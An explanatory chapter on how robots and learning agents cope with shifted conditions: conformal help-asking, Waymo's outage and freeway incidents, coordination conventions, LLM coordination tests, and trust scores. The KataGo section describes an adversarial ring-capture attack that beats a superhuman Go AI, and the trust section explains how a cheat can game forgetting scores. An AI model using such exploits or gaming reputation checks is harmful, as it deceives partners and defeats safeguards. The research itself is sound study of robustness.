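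Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, tested how well a humanoid robot walks outside its training conditions. They trained a simulated version of the robot, which is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. With domain randomisation, it succeeded in 94.1% of attempts within its training ranges and in 89.5% when the researchers widened those ranges by 10%. It did much worse when they added springs to its joints, a kind of change that training had left out. It fell over in two of three training runs and made no progress in the third. The real robot walked well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, but it fell every time on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick.

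Cha and colleagues' own method disturbs the joints with forces from a small neural network with weights drawn at random for each attempt. These disturbances can imitate effects that the simulator has no setting for. Robots trained this way crossed the mat in every run and kept walking with the springs, although at less than half the intended speed. The designer no longer has to think of springs or gym mats specifically, but still has to choose how large the disturbances can be, so Lehman and colleagues' objection to robust training still applies.

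According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained across a very wide range of conditions may move cautiously even on a normal robot, and can lose the precision that a fast task requires. The text recommends measuring the real robot as accurately as practical and randomising only what remains uncertain.

### A robot that asks when it is unsure

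If no single action is good enough across the plausible situations, the agent can ask for help. It then needs a rule for when to ask, because asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having a robot do the work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) bases such a rule on conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The paper's system, KnowNo, controls robots that follow instructions in everyday language, such as "place the bowl in the microwave". If there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the instruction is ambiguous, and choosing the metal bowl could start a fire.

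KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collect a calibration set of, say, 400 situations and label the correct option in each. The score of a situation is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly.
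3. They choose an acceptable failure rate, for example 15%. They sort the 400 scores from low to high and take the one in position 401 × 0.85, rounded up to 341. Call this score q.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose q is 0.8, so the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 0.2. If the model assigns 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal bowl, the robot keeps both options and asks for help. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.05, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead with it.

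The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new situation is of the same kind as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 341, which means the correct option is in the robot's set, is 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards certain answer letters, planning still met the 85% target, but the robot would have needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

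In a test where a real robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, the robot completed 74% of its tasks, against a target of 75%, and asked for help in 58% of steps. With a simpler rule, which keeps the most likely options until their probabilities reach a chosen total, it did about as well but asked in 72% of steps. Without any help, it completed 38% of its tasks. The tests used language models from 2023, and a robot with a better model would presumably ask less. The guarantee also requires that the person answers correctly and that the robot has identified the objects in front of it.

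### What a shift does to the guarantee

The argument about ranks holds only if the old situations and the new one are exchangeable, which Laplace's rule also assumes. KnowNo satisfies this condition by drawing all its situations independently from one source. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later system for robot planning, calibrates the same way.

Suppose the robot moves from an office kitchen to a family home, where the model often misjudges which things belong together. If the correct option now has a probability below 0.2 in 40% of situations, the robot's set contains it only 60% of the time instead of 85%. The robot may not ask for help more often, because it asks when several options look plausible. If the model assigns a high probability to one wrong option and low probabilities to the rest, the set contains only the wrong option and the robot carries it out. Recalibrating in the new home would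 restore the guarantee, but somebody first has to notice that the old calibration no longer applies.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a version that corrects itself. Let α be the share of misses one is prepared to accept, where a miss is a set without the correct answer. The program builds each set with a working level a, which starts at α, and then updates it:

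a ← a + η(α − m)

Here m is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η scales the adjustment. Lowering a makes the sets larger. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, each miss lowers a by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so a stays steady only if about one set in ten misses.

No assumption about the data is necessary. If a falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so there are no misses and a rises again. If a exceeds 1, the set is empty, so every prediction is a miss and a falls. The level therefore stays between −η and 1 + η, which means that the total of all the adjustments has a limit. After T predictions, the share of misses can differ from 0.1 by at most

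(0.9 + η)/(ηT) = 181/T

In tests on data for 12 stocks, Gibbs and Candès found that the ordinary method failed badly for some, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version stayed close to its target for all 12.

After 1,000 predictions, this guarantee still allows up to 28% of sets to miss the correct answer, compared with the target of 10%, and the limit falls to 12% only after about 10,000 predictions. The guarantee is also an average over time, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, so it gives no assurance about any particular decision. For example, a program could meet the target by listing every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answers the tenth time, but its sets would be useless.

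The program also has to find out the correct answer after each prediction. A stock trader sees how the price moved, but a robot that acts without asking may never find out what its owner wanted. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the adaptive method to cases where an expert gives feedback only occasionally.

### When one mistake is too many

Averages are little comfort if a single error can't be undone, because small risks add up over a long task. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore judge an agent by its chance of getting through the whole task without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at the individual steps. At each step, the agent sees an input, such as a description of the road ahead, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its regret is

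(the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps) − (the agent's chance)

The agent never sees how risky its actions are and cannot experiment to find out. To learn from the mentor about inputs it has not asked about, it needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the mentor's action is right for one input, using it for a similar input adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant.

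Even with this assumption, safety is provably impossible in general. If an agent asks for help on an ever smaller share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and picks the safe action in each independently. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the agent has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten, and half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but there are about 450,000 of them, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe through all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

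The result changes if the agent knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a family simple enough to learn by ordinary means. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm assigns each candidate policy a weight, which it lowers when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It asks for help at random times, and also whenever the current input is too far from every input for which the mentor has shown the action it is considering. As the number of steps grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero.

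The share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe each input. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the share after a million steps is about 10% for n = 1 but 72% for n = 10, and a camera image takes far more than ten numbers to describe. The theorem shows that asking for help can in principle make an agent both safe and independent, but it does not describe a system that anyone could use in traffic.

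It also does not cover every change in the environment. The mentor has to follow one fixed policy, and local generalisation limits how much the risks can vary over time. If a bridge becomes dangerous while everything the agent can observe stays the same, the mentor's earlier advice is wrong, and the agent has no reason to ask again. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to earning a high reward as well as avoiding catastrophe in environments where some actions are irreversible.

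### When every car asks at once

KnowNo and Plaut and colleagues' algorithm both assume that help arrives as soon as the agent asks for it. That assumption failed in December 2025 for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

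Suppose 1,000 cars each ask a question every 100 minutes, and the staff can answer 20 questions a minute. Normally ten questions arrive each minute, which is half of what the staff can handle. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, 100 questions arrive in the first minute, and most of the fleet is soon standing still. An average rate of asking, such as KnowNo's 58% of steps, does not show this danger, because the same event makes all the cars unsure at once. Waiting cars can also block each other, as some of the taxis did, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Staff who treat each car as a separate case may then be unable to clear the jam.

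Stopping is a sensible precaution for one car at one junction, but hundreds of stationary cars can hold up fire engines. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. After the incident, it began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This information makes the situation easier to identify and so reduces the need for help, but only in the kind of event that Waymo now expects.

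### When the cars did not hold back

On Californian freeways, by contrast, cars went ahead where they should have stopped. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after cars had driven into construction zones. In June, it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because the software had several times failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that freeway rides resumed in July.

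The correction was not enough. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic the next day. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too. It said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

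A rule for asking for help is useful only if something triggers it. Software that fails to recognise a closed ramp treats it as a familiar open one, so it doesn't ask. Similarly, a KnowNo robot doesn't ask when only one option remains, even if that option is wrong. Asking more readily would catch some of these cases, but it would also bring back the queue of requests seen in San Francisco.

Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

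These figures and the ban are compatible, because an average over all miles can hide poor performance in rare situations. Suppose people crashed at the same rate everywhere, while Waymo's cars crashed 82% less often than people on 999 miles out of every thousand but ten times as often on the other. Waymo's overall crash rate would still be 81% lower. The DMV therefore requires Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it reconsiders the ban.

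## When other agents are what changes

Rival robots may crowd onto a bridge because they saw the delivery robot save time there. The delivery robot's record of quick crossings is then out of date, partly because the robot acted on it. If the bridge closed instead, the record would also be out of date, but the robot's crossings wouldn't be the cause.

When several agents learn at the same time, each agent's best action depends on what the others do, which can change as they learn. Researchers call this the moving-target problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from the single-agent case, where the environment itself changes. With several learners, the environment's rules can stay the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected reward can change even if its own policy has not, because the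 other agents have updated theirs.

### Matching pennies, step by step

In the game of matching pennies, robots A and B each show one side of a coin. A wins if the sides match, and B wins if they differ. Each robot counts the other's past choices, expects the most common one, and plays the best reply to it. If the counts are equal, it repeats its last choice. Game theorists call this way of learning fictitious play.

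Suppose B shows heads in the first ten rounds without using its record. A also shows heads and wins every time. Then B starts to learn.

| Rounds | A shows | B shows | Winner | Why the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | heads | heads | A | B starts using its record, which contains only heads |
| 11–21 | heads | tails | B | A has now seen 11 tails and 10 heads |
| 22–43 | tails | tails | A | B has now seen 22 tails and 21 heads |
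| 44–67 | tails | heads | B | A has now seen 34 heads and 33 tails |
| 68–93 | heads | heads | A | B has now seen 47 heads and 46 tails |

In round 94, B switches to tails again, and the cycle continues. Each run ends because the winner repeats the same choice until the loser can detect it from its record, and the runs get longer as the records grow.

Discounting old results makes the robots react sooner but does not end the cycle. If each robot replies only to the other's latest choice, the winner changes every round and the same four pairs of choices repeat forever. This rule is also easy to exploit. A always copies B's last choice, so if B works this out, it can win by switching its choice every round.

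A can protect itself by tossing its coin, which wins half the rounds on average whatever B does. If both robots toss their coins, they play the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Learning does not always lead to an equilibrium. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) shows that under two other learning rules, the players' behaviour in matching pennies keeps cycling, although its average over time approaches the equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts how Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that fictitious play fails to reach equilibrium in some games, which upset the common belief that learning explains why players would reach one.

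### Partners with private conventions

Agents that share a reward have less reason to keep changing. They can settle on a way of working together, but it may fail as soon as one of them gets a new partner.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves (self-play). They did very well with their copies but much worse with a program that imitated people. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to walk in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

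Carroll and colleagues then paired 60 people with different agents in five kitchens. An agent that had practised with a simple model of human play beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people adapted to the agents' habits.

Self-play had already produced very strong players of Go and other competitive games. Carroll and colleagues explain why cooperative games are different: an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that planned for perfect play, whereas a partner's mistakes hurt it. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) adds that competing copies of an agent keep creating new situations for each other, while cooperating copies have no incentive to leave a convention that works.

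Suppose a red and a blue agent have to go to different squares. Half of all training runs settle on "red goes up, blue goes down" and half on the reverse. Each agent always succeeds with the partner from its own run, but a red and a blue agent from separate runs will head for the same square half the time.

#### Varying the kitchens and the partners

Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general habits. Jha and colleagues tested this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their agents practised only with themselves, but when paired with people, they outscored agents that had practised with varied partners in a single kitchen. People also rated them as better partners than any other agents in the study.

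Training in varied kitchens does not eliminate private conventions, however. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a task with two goals, where both agents must stop at the same one. Self-play agents that had trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions, but not with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

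The agents with both kinds of variety also earned the highest average scores when playing with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens. One of these agents adjusted to its partner's skill. It put its onion in the nearest pot when it could rely on a skilled partner to add the next one, but used the onion to complete a soup in the other pot when its partner was weak.

Such an agent can still meet a person unlike any of its training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup, even though it takes longer. An agent trained only with partners who made onion soup ruined this person's plan.

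### Language models with different conventions

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people cooperate, so we might expect them to do better with strangers. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small guessing game. One model sees a cat or a dog, and its partner must guess which. They gain 10 for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. The first model can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that its partner sees the animal.

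Removing the wall guarantees 5. Suppose the partner always guesses, and let q be the chance that it interprets the light as intended. The light is then worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

This is more than 5 only if q is above 75%. The models had not agreed on anything beforehand, so they should have removed the wall, but many used the light. Gemini 3 Pro switched it on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean a dog, and each described its own reading as the usual or natural one.

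Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did remove the wall. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 removed it more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It usually switched the light on for both animals, which gave its partner no information. In some simpler games, though, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that pairs of copies often coordinated well without communicating, especially when they only had to choose the same action, but larger teams did much worse.

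Communication does not guarantee success either. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents half of a maze's map each and let them discuss the route freely. Nearly all of the 32 models they tested did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves. In one conversation, one agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. They didn't notice the mismatch because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. Stronger models tended to define their coordinates in the first message, and a weaker model did better when it took over a conversation that a strong model had begun.

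Developers could also agree on general principles in advance. When Hayler and colleagues told all the models to avoid conventions that could just as well be reversed, the models consistently removed the wall. But the same instruction made them too cautious in other games, where they kept choosing the safe option even though they could have built up a convention as they played.

### Opponents who look for gaps

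An opponent can deliberately create situations that an agent's experience does not cover. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by self-play and plays far better than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. According to the project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

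The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several top programs.

As with Waymo's cars, a good average record can hide poor performance in rare situations, but an opponent that knows how to create those situations can do so in every game. Carroll and colleagues' argument about competitive games therefore holds only for an agent whose judgement is sound in the positions its opponent can reach.

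*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

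| Defended program | Games won by a new attacker | Program's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did help against the earlier attackers, which won only a few per cent of their games against the program that went through nine rounds. The new attacker in the third row won just 4% when the program used 4,096 search steps, though another won 42% even at 65,536. KataGo needs only about 64 steps to play at a superhuman level. Defending against a known attack was easy, but a new attacker could find a gap in each defended program, often with a variation on the ring. To people, these variations hardly differ. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, a paper from the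 end of 2025, still mentions these attacks as an example of the imperfections of superhuman programs.

### Beliefs about a new partner

Ad hoc teamwork is the study of agents that join unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything first. As *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) explains, the traditional approach gives each known type of partner a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, as an agent can do for hidden contexts. More recent systems use a neural network to summarise the partner's behaviour.

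Suppose an agent in the ring-shaped kitchen knows two types of partner. One walks clockwise 80% of the time and the other 20%. If both are equally likely at first, two clockwise moves raise the probability of the clockwise type to

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

The agent should then walk clockwise too. But the partner may be a third type, who follows the agent. The agent would then mistake an effect of its own behaviour for evidence of the partner's fixed habit. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) lists teammates who also learn and adapt as an open problem.

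Designers can at least widen the range of partners an agent trains with. *ROTATE* (2025) generates partners with whom the agent currently has the largest regret. It keeps only competent ones, because an incompetent partner does badly with anyone and the agent learns little from it.

### Trust scores that forget

If an agent deals with the same partner repeatedly, it can keep a trust score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from the formula

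trust = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

where r is the number of good dealings and s the number of bad ones. This is Laplace's rule, which ignores the order of results, so 20 good dealings followed by 5 bad ones still give a score of 21/27, or 0.78.

Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, which multiplies both totals before each new dealing is counted. With a factor of 0.7:

1. After 20 good dealings, r = 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7¹⁹ = 3.33.
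2. The five bad dealings reduce this to 3.33 × 0.7⁵ = 0.56.
3. Over the same five dealings, s grows to 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ = 2.77.
4. The score is 1.56/5.33, or 0.29.

The agent now has a clear warning, but it can never trust anyone fully. Even a partner with a perfect record scores at most 0.81, because r cannot exceed 3.33.

Moderate forgetting may work better. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) recalculated trust scores from negotiations between language-model agents, some of which were adversaries. A forgetting factor of 0.9 identified 91.0% of the adversaries, compared with 89.8% for 0.7 and for no forgetting, and 86.5% for 0.5.

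#### How a cheat regains trust

Fast forgetting also helps a partner that cheats and then behaves well for a while. With a forgetting factor of 0.7, five good dealings raise the score from 0.29 to 0.73. Without forgetting, a partner with a similar score after 7 good and 18 bad dealings would need about 42 more good ones to recover as far. A cheat that learns how the score works can therefore alternate between honesty and fraud.

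Someone can also earn trust through small honest dealings and then attempt a large fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from honest sales and partly from rating each other. Giving more weight to valuable transactions makes it harder to build trust through small sales.

Another remedy is to make trust slow to gain and quick to lose, as *DynaTrust* (2026) does for teams of language-model agents. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) defines two different forgetting factors, which would let an agent forget good conduct faster than bad. With a factor of 0.7 for good dealings and 0.95 for bad ones, the score after the same 20 good and 5 bad dealings is 0.22, and the cheat needs 39 good dealings instead of five to get back to 0.73.

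But this heavily penalizes honest partners that sometimes make mistakes. A partner that fails by accident in one out of ten dealings would score about 0.57 on average, compared with 0.75 if both factors were 0.7.
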